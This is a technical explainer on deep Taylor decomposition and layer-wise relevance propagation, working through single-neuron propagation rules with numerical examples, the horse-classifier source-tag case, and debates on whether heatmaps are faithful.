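# Deep Taylor Decomposition: Explaining Neural Network Decisions and Validating the Explanations

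## What an explanation of one prediction claims, and why it needs checking

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) explains one prediction of a neural network. It takes the score that the network computes for an input, such as the "cat" score for a photograph, and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share, called its relevance. A heatmap shows the relevances of all pixels as an image. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and a journal version followed in 2017. The examples in these papers are images, but the method also works on time series or any other input that a neural network can process.

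People usually want such an explanation so they can verify what the network relies on. High accuracy on test data does not show whether that is the object in the picture or some artefact of the data set. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) singles out medicine and self-driving cars as fields where the difference matters.

### A network and its score

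A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In a ReLU network, short for "rectified linear unit", that function replaces every negative sum by zero. A neuron $j$ with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$ therefore outputs

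$$x_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

This number is the neuron's activation. The pixel values are the network's input. In a classifier, the top layer has one neuron per class, whose value is the output score $f(x)$ for that class. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed when a prediction is explained.

The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input feature. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes them all.

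Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights 2 and 1, and bias −1. On the input (1, 2), the sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3, and its gradient equals the weights, (2, 1). On the input (0, 0.5), the sum is −0.5, and both the output and the gradient are zero.

### Sensitivity and decomposition

Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient as the explanation and scores each feature by its squared derivative, $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. For a network that detects cars, a high score means that changing the pixel would make the picture more like a car or less like one. Decomposition addresses the more basic question of what makes this picture a car, and its relevances have to add up to the network's output. Sensitivity scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how the function varies around the input, as Montavon and colleagues point out in their tutorial. In the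 two-input neuron, the sensitivities are 4 and 1, which add up to 5 although the output is 3. One input scores four times as high as the other, even though both contribute 2 to the weighted sum.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_p x_p w_p$. A natural decomposition gives pixel $p$ the relevance $x_p w_p$, while sensitivity analysis gives it $w_p^2$, which does not depend on the pixel's value. A feature that is absent from the picture can therefore have high sensitivity. In the paper's photograph of a scooter, sensitivity was high on stretches of empty street because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the classifier's score, even though the bare street is hardly evidence of a scooter.

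Decomposition fits the question better, but it has no unique answer. Setting only the first input of the example neuron to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, a drop of 2. Setting only the second input to zero also lowers it by 2. The two drops add up to 4, but the output is only 3 because the bias subtracts 1. Someone has to choose how to divide that loss between the inputs. Shares of 1.5 and 1.5 look fair, but 2 and 1 also add up to 3. Every decomposition method involves a choice like this, which is repeated at every neuron in a deep network.

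### From hand-picked rules to a derivation

DTD was intended to justify the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had proposed a few months earlier in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to explain a score relative to the points where the classifier is undecided ($f = 0$). They argued that the gradient at the input does not do this, because it has no direct relation to the size of the score and may lead towards a nearby local optimum where the classification is unchanged.

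LRP instead hands the score down through the layers. Each neuron passes its relevance on to its own inputs, and the total must stay the same from one layer to the next:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}.$$

Bach and colleagues said explicitly that this is a set of constraints that does not determine a single algorithm. They proposed rules that satisfy the constraints, such as giving each input relevance in proportion to what it fed into the neuron, but the constraints gave no reason to prefer those rules over others. Montavon and colleagues, all five of whom had co-written the LRP paper, soon conceded that the choice among possible rules had been "mainly heuristic".

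A Taylor expansion gave explanations a firmer basis. It approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus the gradient there times the displacement from that point. If the reference is a root point, where the score is zero, the gradient term splits the whole score among the pixels, apart from an approximation error. However, finding a good root point for a complete network requires a slow numerical search that may fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore expanded the relevance of each neuron separately, where a root is easier to find. The resulting backward rules resembled the LRP rules, with particular values for parameters that users had previously set by hand.

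### What the formal properties leave open

Montavon and colleagues stated in advance what they required of a heatmap. Let $f$ be a function whose value is never negative and measures how much of an object the network detects in image $x$, and let $R_p(x)$ be the relevance of pixel $p$. A method of producing heatmaps is *conservative* if the relevances always add up to the score,

$$\forall x:\quad f(x) = \sum_p R_p(x),$$

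and *positive* if none of them is ever below zero,

$$\forall x, p:\quad R_p(x) \ge 0.$$

An explanation is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive. When the network detects nothing and $f(x) = 0$, a consistent explanation must assign zero relevance to every pixel, leaving the heatmap blank, because there is no negative relevance to cancel positive relevance. Sensitivity analysis is positive but not conservative.

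Positivity is a stronger requirement than it looks because it assumes, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge, that no pixel is evidence against the detected object. LRP in general does not assume this, and negative relevance represents evidence against the class. For example, when Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) explained a photograph for the class "sheep" in *Analyzing Classifiers*, they obtained negative relevance on a human face, which a positive heatmap could not have shown.

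The LRP paper gives an example of a decomposition that adds up correctly but makes little sense. It is a rule for linear classifiers that gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, which Bach and colleagues considered unrealistic for many problems. Whenever the score is positive, this rule passes both of the tests above.

Montavon and colleagues themselves gave two blunter examples. One heatmap spreads the score evenly over all $d$ pixels, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel:

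$$R_p(x) = \frac{1}{d}\, f(x) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_p(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is the first pixel} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One experiment in the paper used 28-by-56-pixel images of two handwritten digits and a network trained to output 100 whenever one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. For a score of 100, the even heatmap gives each of the 1,568 pixels a relevance of about 0.064. The one-pixel heatmap gives all 100 to a pixel in the top corner, which is normally black background. Both heatmaps are conservative, positive and consistent, but neither depends on where the digit is or on anything else about the image except its score.

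Further requirements can exclude some of these cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, includes sensitivity in another sense of the word, which requires that a feature that changes the prediction receive some relevance. The one-pixel heatmap violates this requirement, but the even heatmap does not. Montavon and colleagues did not believe that a complete list of requirements was possible. They thought the choice of algorithm had to supply the rest of the meaning, within the constraints set by the definitions. A proof that a method is consistent therefore rules out certain bookkeeping mistakes but does not establish whether the relevance is on the right pixels.

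### When a heatmap looks wrong

If a heatmap highlights an absurd feature, the model may really be using that feature, or the explanation method may have wrongly assigned relevance to it. The heatmap alone can't show which. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) describes this inability to locate the source of an error as a central obstacle to designing explanation methods. Experiments on the model can help, but altering the data can introduce artefacts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced a rival method called integrated gradients, reports that its authors could think of no empirical test that could distinguish between errors in the model, errors in the explanation method, and artefacts of altering the data.

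For a model trained on real data, there is normally no correct heatmap to compare an explanation with. The network relies on whatever it learned, which may be very different from what a person would look at, so *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls such a ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined". Agreement among methods cannot replace it either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

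Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because each is right relative to its own assumptions. That holds for the example neuron, where the methods disagree about how to divide the bias among the inputs. But it is too permissive as a general position, because the one-pixel heatmap also follows exactly from a clearly stated rule, yet it is worthless as an account of what the network used.

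### The horse classifier and the source tag

In one well-known case, researchers were able to tell a flaw in the model from a flaw in the method. *Analyzing Classifiers* compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises statistics of many small image regions and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Over all twenty object classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72.12%, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier. But on horses the two were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

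The LRP heatmaps placed relevance on the horse for the network, but almost entirely in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues found a small copyright tag in that corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) re-examined the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* and reported that about a fifth of the horse images have such a source tag. Nobody had noticed the tags earlier, and test accuracy could not reveal the shortcut because the test photographs had the same tags.

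A fault in LRP could have produced this suspicious heatmap, but Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the suspicion by editing the photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened considerably, while the deep network's stayed virtually the same. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled as a car, and its answer changed to "horse". These results don't depend on LRP, because they come from running the classifier forwards on altered images.

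The result shows that the tag drives the "horse" score, but not that LRP gave the tag the right amount of relevance. It also concerns LRP on a Fisher vector classifier, not DTD on a ReLU network. The heatmaps in *Analyzing Classifiers* were not conservative either. For the Fisher vectors, Bach and colleagues chose a numerically stabilised rule that breaks conservation, because it did best when they perturbed the regions it ranked highest. Together with the two trivial heatmaps, this shows that conservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a heatmap to be useful.

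The deep network also had a weakness. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps automatically by similarity and found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that preprocessing adds along the image borders to make pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes.

Machine learning researchers call such behaviour a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading his questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

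### Plausible and faithful explanations

The heatmap on the source tag looks like a mistake to anyone who expects a horse classifier to rely on the horse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. The tag heatmap was implausible and, as far as the edits could establish, faithful. If LRP had placed the relevance on the horse's head, viewers would have accepted the heatmap, and the classifier's reliance on the tag would have stayed hidden.

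Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

Two common ways of checking heatmaps fail by this standard. One is to ask people whether an explanation looks right, but they can only judge whether it is plausible, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The other is to compare the heatmap with human annotations, such as by measuring how much relevance falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. This also fails because a method scores well for showing what the model should have used, so the heatmap that exposed the source tag would have scored poorly.

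An explanation's usefulness is also an unreliable guide to whether it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be wrong about what the model had used.

That leaves indirect tests of the model's behaviour, such as removing the features with the highest relevance and measuring how the score changes. Each test rests on its own assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results still vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and because someone will find an input on which any given method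 fails. They proposed instead to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

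## Deriving the propagation rule for a single neuron

A linear classifier is easy to decompose because its score is already a sum with one term per pixel. A deep network mixes the pixels at every layer, but a Taylor expansion approximates it near a root point with a sum of this kind. Montavon and colleagues trace this use of Taylor expansion to econometrics, where Bazen and Joutard described it in 2013 as a nonlinear version of a method that Oaxaca used in 1973 to study wage differences between men and women.

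### Expanding the whole network at a root point

At a root point $\tilde x$, the first-order expansion of the network's score $f(x)$ is

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x} (x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f(\tilde x)$ is zero, and $\varepsilon$ stands for the second- and higher-order terms. The relevance of pixel $p$ is its term in the sum:

$$R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x} (x_p - \tilde x_p).$$

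A pixel receives relevance only if it differs between the image and the root and the score at the root is sensitive to it. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary building detector. The root is a copy of the input photograph with the building blurred, so the difference $x - \tilde x$ is nonzero only in the building, and the surrounding trees and sky receive no relevance.

The result depends heavily on the root. Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where it equals 6. At the root (0, 3) the gradient is (3, 0), and the relevances are (6, 0). At the root (2, 0) they are (0, 6). At the root (0, 0) the gradient is zero and neither feature receives anything. The whole score is then in the second-order term, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, gives as

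$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,i'} \big[\nabla^2 f(\tilde x)\big]_{ii'} (x_i - \tilde x_i)(x_{i'} - \tilde x_{i'}).$$

Here $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Most of the products in the second-order term involve two features, so it is unclear which feature should get the credit. Montavon and colleagues therefore leave out the higher-order terms, and any part of the score that those terms contain is missing from the heatmap.

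They consider a root good if it removes the detected object and otherwise changes the image as little as possible. In mathematical terms, this is the nearest root, the solution of

$$\min_{\xi} \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and }\ \xi \in \mathcal X,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of admissible inputs. If every real-valued input is admissible and $f$ is smooth, the shortest path from $x$ to the surface $f = 0$ meets that surface at a right angle. The gradient is also at right angles to the surface, so $x - \tilde x$ is a positive multiple of the gradient. Each relevance is then a positive multiple of a squared derivative, and none can be negative.

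This argument fails if the gradient at the root is zero. The gradient is zero at every root of a smooth score that never falls below zero, because each root is then a minimum. Montavon and colleagues list the method as positive for ReLU networks, but they rely on a smooth approximation of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero.

No general formula gives the nearest root, so an optimiser has to approach it in steps, each of which evaluates and differentiates the whole network. The problem is not necessarily convex, so the optimiser may stop before reaching the nearest root. Montavon and colleagues thought the search required too much computation for CaffeNet and GoogleNet, the two large image classifiers in their experiments.

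Even if the search finds a root, that root may not be useful. In the journal version of the paper, Montavon and colleagues cite a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that the nearest root of a large network is often an adversarial example, visually indistinguishable from the original image. Such a root still shows the building, and the difference $x - \tilde x$ is too hard to interpret to support a meaningful heatmap.

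Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, suggest a more general cause. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, each with one fixed gradient, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root is in the same region as the image, and that region may be tiny. Outside that region, the gradient can be very different, and the error has no general bound.

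The digit-pair experiments show how much relevance can be lost. Montavon and colleagues counted the nearest point where the score had fallen below a tenth of its original value as a root. If the network had been linear between that point and the image, the heatmap would have contained over 90% of the score. In their test on a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, a large fraction of the relevance was lost. The journal version reports that relevance was also lost with two such layers, and that some of the rest was wrongly assigned to the digit the network was supposed to ignore.

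ReLU networks without biases avoid both the search and the lost relevance. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $t$ multiplies every activation by $t$, so $f(tx) = t f(x)$. Shrinking the input towards zero therefore brings the score to zero without switching any neuron on or off, and the gradient stays the same all the way. Using the limit of this path as the root, Montavon and colleagues obtain

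$$R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\, x_p,$$

with no remainder. This explanation is called gradient × input, and it jumps wherever the gradient does. The tutorial's example is the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a small ReLU network without biases can compute exactly. At the input (2, 1.99) the relevances are (2, 0), and at (1.99, 2) they are (0, 2), although the inputs are almost identical and the score is 2 in both cases.

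### One neuron and a search direction

DTD avoids these difficulties by expanding each neuron separately. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, treat the first-order expansion as correct for one neuron. They then add constraints on the inputs and further layers, departing from the original expansion as little as possible. The neuron is

$$R = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_i + b\Big), \qquad b \le 0,$$

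where $R$ is both its output and the relevance that its inputs have to share. As a running example, take the input $x = (2, 1, 1)$, the weights $w = (1, -1, 2)$ and the bias $b = -1$. The sum is 2 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the output is 2. The second feature has a negative weight and lowers the output by 1.

On all inputs with a positive sum, which make up the neuron's active set, the neuron is a linear function with gradient $w$. An expansion there has no higher-order terms. The active set ends at the plane where the sum is exactly zero, and every point on that plane can serve as a root. The only remaining choice is how to get there from $x$. Pick a direction $v$ and move a distance $t$ against it:

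$$\tilde x_i = x_i - t\, v_i.$$

Putting this point into the equation of the plane determines $t$:

$$\sum_i (x_i - t v_i) w_i + b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{\sum_i x_i w_i + b}{\sum_i v_i w_i} = \frac{R}{\sum_i v_i w_i}.$$

The derivative with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$, so the feature's term in the expansion is

$$R_i = w_i (x_i - \tilde x_i) = t\, v_i w_i = \frac{v_i w_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'}}\, R.$$

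All the rules below come from this formula. The shares add up to one, so the result is conservative for every direction $v$ that reaches the plane. If $v$ is parallel to the plane, it never reaches it, and the denominator is zero. The length of $v$ cancels, so it has no effect. Every relevance is zero or positive as long as every product $v_i w_i$ is. If the neuron is inactive, $x$ is already a root, so the displacement is zero and every feature gets zero relevance.

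The ReLU has a kink at the plane, where the gradient is zero on one side and $w$ on the other. The derivation uses the gradient from the active side, as Sixt and Landgraf explain. Montavon and colleagues get the same gradient by placing the root just inside the active set, where the output is almost zero. The expansion would also be exact at any other point in the active set, but it would leave part of the output unexplained. At a point where the example neuron still outputs 0.5, only 1.5 of the original output of 2 would be assigned to the features.

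A point deep in the inactive region is also unusable as a root. At the origin, the example neuron has a sum of −1, so its output and gradient are both zero, and an expansion there gives every feature zero relevance. Sixt and Landgraf use this kind of example against the original DTD paper, which required $b \le 0$ on the grounds that this makes the origin a root. They are right about the origin, but the derivation for one neuron doesn't need the origin to be a root. With $b \le 0$, the sum is zero or negative at the origin and positive at $x$, so the line between them meets the plane at a usable root.

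### Any real input: the w²-rule

If the features can take any real value, the nearest root is always admissible. The shortest way to the plane runs along the weight vector, so $v_i = w_i$, and the general formula becomes the w²-rule:

$$R_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'}^2}\, R.$$

In the example, the squared weights are 1, 1 and 4, so the features receive 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 of the output. Their relevances are (1/3, 1/3, 4/3). The root is (5/3, 4/3, 1/3), where the sum is 5/3 − 4/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 0.

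The second feature lowers the output, but it has positive relevance because its value is lower in the actual input than at the root, which helps the neuron to fire. To switch the neuron off, the root search raises this feature from 1 to 4/3.

The w²-rule is related to sensitivity analysis, whose scores for this neuron are 1, 1 and 4. Montavon and colleagues show that sensitivity analysis is a Taylor expansion at a point a tiny step from the input in the direction in which the function falls fastest. Subtracting 0.01 times the weight vector from the input gives (1.99, 1.01, 0.98), where the neuron still outputs 1.94. The expansion therefore distributes only 0.06 among the features, in the ratio 1:1:4, and leaves the other 1.94 unexplained. The w²-rule continues along the same line to the plane where the output reaches zero, so it distributes the full output in the same ratio.

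The shares depend only on the weights, so a feature whose value is zero receives the same share as any other feature with a weight of the same size. The data affect the result only through $R$.

The nearest root can also be an impossible input. On the input (4, 1, 0.5) the example neuron outputs 3, and its nearest root is (3.5, 1.5, −0.5). If the inputs are outputs of other ReLU neurons, −0.5 can never occur.

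### Positive inputs: the z⁺-rule

Inputs that come from ReLU neurons are never negative. Moving from $x$ straight towards the origin keeps them that way, because every feature shrinks in proportion. With $v_i = x_i$ the general formula gives the z-rule, which Bach and colleagues had already proposed for LRP:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'}}\, R.$$

The products $x_i w_i$ in the example are 2, −1 and 2, so the relevances are (4/3, −2/3, 4/3). They add up to 2, but the second is negative, so the z-rule is conservative but not positive.

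The z⁺-rule avoids negative relevance by shrinking only the features with positive weights and leaving the others unchanged. The direction is $v_i = x_i$ where $w_i > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. Writing $w_i^+$ for the positive part of a weight, which is the weight itself if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'}^+}\, R.$$

In the example, $v$ is (2, 0, 1) and the products are 2, 0 and 2. The relevances are (1, 0, 1), and the root is (1, 1, 1/2).

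To prove that the search stays within the positive inputs, Montavon and colleagues consider the end of the path, where every feature with a positive weight has reached zero. Only negative contributions and the bias remain, so the neuron's output is zero and the path must have met the plane on the way. In the example, the path ends at (0, 1, 0), with a sum of −2. If no feature makes a positive contribution, the denominator of the rule is zero, but the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. For positive inputs, the rule coincides with LRP-α1β0, one setting of the αβ-rule in the original LRP paper.

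The proof fails if inputs can be negative. On the input (2, −2, 1), each feature adds 2 to the sum, and the neuron outputs 5. The z⁺-rule would assign (2.5, 0, 2.5), giving the second feature nothing because its weight is negative, although it contributes as much as the others. The neuron also outputs 1 at the end of the path, where the first and third features are zero, so the root is further along, where both are negative.

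A positive bias causes a similar problem. If the example neuron had a bias of 2, its output on (2, 1, 1) would be 5, and it would still output 1 after the first and third features had reached zero. Trained networks often have such biases. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra input that receives its own share, adding $\max(0, b)$ to the denominator. The denominator is then 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the first feature, the third feature and the bias each receive 5/3. The shares still add up to 5, but the features receive only 10/3 in total.

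### Inputs between bounds: the zᴮ-rule

Pixel values have a smallest admissible value $l_i \le 0$ and a largest admissible value $h_i \ge 0$. They may be negative, which rules out the z⁺-rule, and the w²-rule can push them past their bounds. For such inputs the search moves each feature towards the bound that reduces the neuron's output. A feature with a positive weight moves towards $l_i$ and one with a negative weight towards $h_i$, so the direction is

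$$v_i = \begin{cases} x_i - l_i & \text{if } w_i > 0 \\ x_i - h_i & \text{if } w_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

Writing $w_i^-$ for the negative part of a weight, the general formula becomes the zᴮ-rule, where B stands for the box of admissible inputs:

$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i - l_i w_i^+ - h_i w_i^-}{\sum_{i'} \big(x_{i'} w_{i'} - l_{i'} w_{i'}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'}^-\big)}\, R.$$

The path starts at an admissible input and ends at a corner of the box, so it stays inside the box. At that corner no feature contributes positively, so with $b \le 0$ the output is zero. The numerator equals $(x_i - l_i)\, w_i^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_i^-$. The first term is a product of two nonnegative numbers and the second is a product of two nonpositive numbers, so both terms are nonnegative.

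With $l = -1$ and $h = 3$ for every feature, the direction in the example is (3, −2, 2), and multiplying its components by the weights gives 3, 2 and 4. The features therefore receive 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9 of the output, which amounts to 2/3, 4/9 and 8/9. The root is (4/3, 13/9, 5/9).

Unlike the w²-rule, the zᴮ-rule takes the pixel values into account. A pixel with a positive weight receives no relevance at its lower bound and more as it gets brighter, while a pixel with a negative weight receives none at its upper bound and more as it gets darker.

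### What the input domain leaves undecided

The three rules give three different explanations of one neuron on one input, and each explanation adds up to 2.

| Rule | Inputs it is meant for | Root | Distance from $x$ | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | any real numbers | (5/3, 4/3, 1/3) | 0.82 | (1/3, 1/3, 4/3) |
| z⁺ | zero or positive | (1, 1, 1/2) | 1.12 | (1, 0, 1) |
| zᴮ | between $l$ and $h$ | (4/3, 13/9, 5/9) | 0.92 | (2/3, 4/9, 8/9) |

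Montavon and colleagues choose a rule based on the input domain. Sixt and Landgraf object that the domain does not determine a unique root. The example supports their objection, since all three roots in the table are positive and between −1 and 3, so each would be admissible in any of the three domains.

The freedom is in fact much greater. Take any three relevances $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ that are zero or positive and add up to 2. The point

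$$\tilde x = \big(2 - r_1,\ \ 1 + r_2,\ \ 1 - r_3/2\big)$$

is on the plane, all its values are between 0 and 3, and an expansion there gives the features exactly these relevances. The root (2, 3, 1), for instance, assigns all the relevance to the second feature, the only one that lowers the output. Conservation, positivity and an admissible root therefore place no restriction on how this neuron divides its output among the features, beyond ruling out negative shares.

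Requiring the nearest admissible root would determine which root to use, and in the example it would select the w²-rule's root for all three domains. The z⁺- and zᴮ-rules instead each take the nearest root along a direction fixed in advance, even when a closer admissible root exists. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the z⁺ direction is not necessarily optimal. Finding the nearest positive root would mean solving an optimisation problem for every neuron, whereas a fixed direction gives a formula that takes almost no time to compute. Later rules, such as the γ-rule, use other directions.

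Montavon and colleagues compared two of the rules on the digit pairs, using a network whose score is the sum of the outputs of 400 ReLU neurons. Each neuron's output was divided among the pixels, and each pixel's relevance was the sum of its shares from all 400 neurons. The bounds for the zᴮ-rule were the lowest and highest pixel values, −0.5 for black and 1.5 for white. Both rules preserved the total and produced no negative relevance, as had been proved. The w²-rule gave blurred heatmaps that did not quite line up with the digits, as might be expected from a rule whose shares ignore the pixel values. The zᴮ-rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it. Montavon and colleagues judged the alignment by eye, so the comparison favours the zᴮ-rule on plausibility but does not show that its heatmaps are more faithful to the network.

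## Passing relevance back through a whole network

DTD explains a deep network by repeating the single-neuron expansion layer by layer. It starts from the output neuron, whose relevance is its score. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use the score before the softmax, the final function that turns class scores into probabilities. To explain a different class, the user starts from that class's output neuron.

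### The missing function below the top layer

The rules for a single neuron apply when its relevance equals its output. In a network with one hidden layer, every hidden neuron meets this condition if the score is the plain sum of their activations, $\sum_j x_j$. This sum must be zero at a root, and ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the only admissible root has every activation at zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each activation is 1, so the expansion gives $R_j = x_j$. Each hidden neuron's relevance is therefore a ReLU function of the pixels, and the w²-, z⁺- or zᴮ-rule can divide it among them.

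With another layer on top, this no longer works. A hidden neuron $j$ now feeds several neurons $k$ in the layer above, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. Under the z⁺-rule that sum is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k.$$

To pass $R_j$ further down, DTD has to expand it as a function of the activations $x_i$ in the layer below. The factor $x_j$ is a known ReLU function of these activations, but the denominators and each $R_k$ depend on them too. The denominators contain all the activations in $x_j$'s layer, and each $R_k$ results from a forward pass to the output and a backward pass from it. Samek and colleagues point out that $R_j$ is still a deterministic function of the activations below, but one too complicated for a reliable Taylor expansion.

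Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the true relevance function with a simpler one, called a relevance model, that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below. This model has the same form as the one-layer network, so the existing rules can divide its output. The original paper proposes two such models.

### Learning the relevance function

The min-max relevance model is a small network that the user trains to predict the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron in the original network. It has its own ReLU neurons with outputs $y_j$, and its prediction $\hat R_k$ is their sum:

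$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad \hat R_k = \sum_j y_j.$$

The bias $a_j$ carries information down from the upper layers. It depends on the relevances $R_l$ that the backward pass has already found there:

$$a_j = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big).$$

Suppose a neuron detects vertical strokes, and the image contains them in both the digit the network has to find and another digit beside it. The lower-layer activations are similar in both places. If the upper layers have assigned no relevance to the second digit, $a_j$ can stay strongly negative there and keep $y_j$ at zero.

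Training adjusts $v_{ij}$, $v_{lj}$ and $d_j$ to minimise the mean squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and the true $R_k$ over the data. The backward pass then gives each $y_j$ a relevance equal to its value and distributes that relevance among the unit's inputs using one of the single-neuron rules, with $v_{ij}$ in place of the network's own weights.

The result is conservative only as far as the prediction is accurate. It is also not unique, because the training problem is not convex and two runs may end with different parameters. Some approximation remains even after training, because the bias $a_j$ depends on upper relevances, which depend on the activations $x_i$, and Montavon and colleagues treat this dependence as weak enough to ignore. The extra training is a practical drawback, since a large network may already have taken weeks or months to train. They wanted to explain such a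 network without fitting further models to its neurons.

### Treating the upper layers as a constant factor

The training-free model starts from the formula for $R_j$ above. Taking $x_j$ out of the sum leaves

$$R_j = x_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+\, R_k}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}.$$

The relevance is the neuron's activation times a factor $c_j$ that summarises what the upper layers made of it. By the product rule, the exact derivative of $R_j$ with respect to a lower activation is

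$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i} = c_j\, w_{ij} + x_j\, \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i}$$

as long as neuron $j$ is active. The training-free model treats $c_j$ as a constant and so drops the second term.

Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ can be treated as constant because the activation $x_j$ affects it only through sums over many neurons. If 400 neurons contribute equally to a denominator, doubling one contribution raises the denominator by a quarter of a percent. Critics have since disputed that this makes $c_j$ constant enough for a Taylor expansion.

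With $c_j$ fixed and positive, the relevance becomes the output of a rescaled ReLU neuron, which Montavon and colleagues call a relevance neuron in their tutorial:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i\, (w_{ij} c_j) + b_j c_j\Big).$$

Its weighted sum is zero on the same plane as the original neuron's, so the root search finds the same root. The z⁺-rule divides the neuron's output in proportion to $x_i w_{ij}^+ c_j$. Since $c_j$ appears in every share, it cancels, leaving the same z⁺-rule as for a single neuron. The relevance $R_i$ that neuron $i$ collects from the layer above again contains its activation $x_i$ as a factor, so the same argument applies one layer down. The short 2016 version of the method by Montavon and colleagues presents this as a proof by induction. At the output neuron, the relevance equals the activation, so the factor is 1. If the product form holds in one layer, the z⁺-rule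 reproduces it in the layer below.

The induction also limits which rules a user can combine. The next expansion requires relevance that is an activation times a nearly constant factor. The w²-rule doesn't produce relevance of this form because its shares don't depend on the activations. The original paper therefore requires the z⁺-rule in every layer except the lowest, where the w²- or zᴮ-rule is allowed because no further expansion follows. Samek and colleagues later made a similar argument for other LRP rules whose shares contain the activation, including the z-rule.

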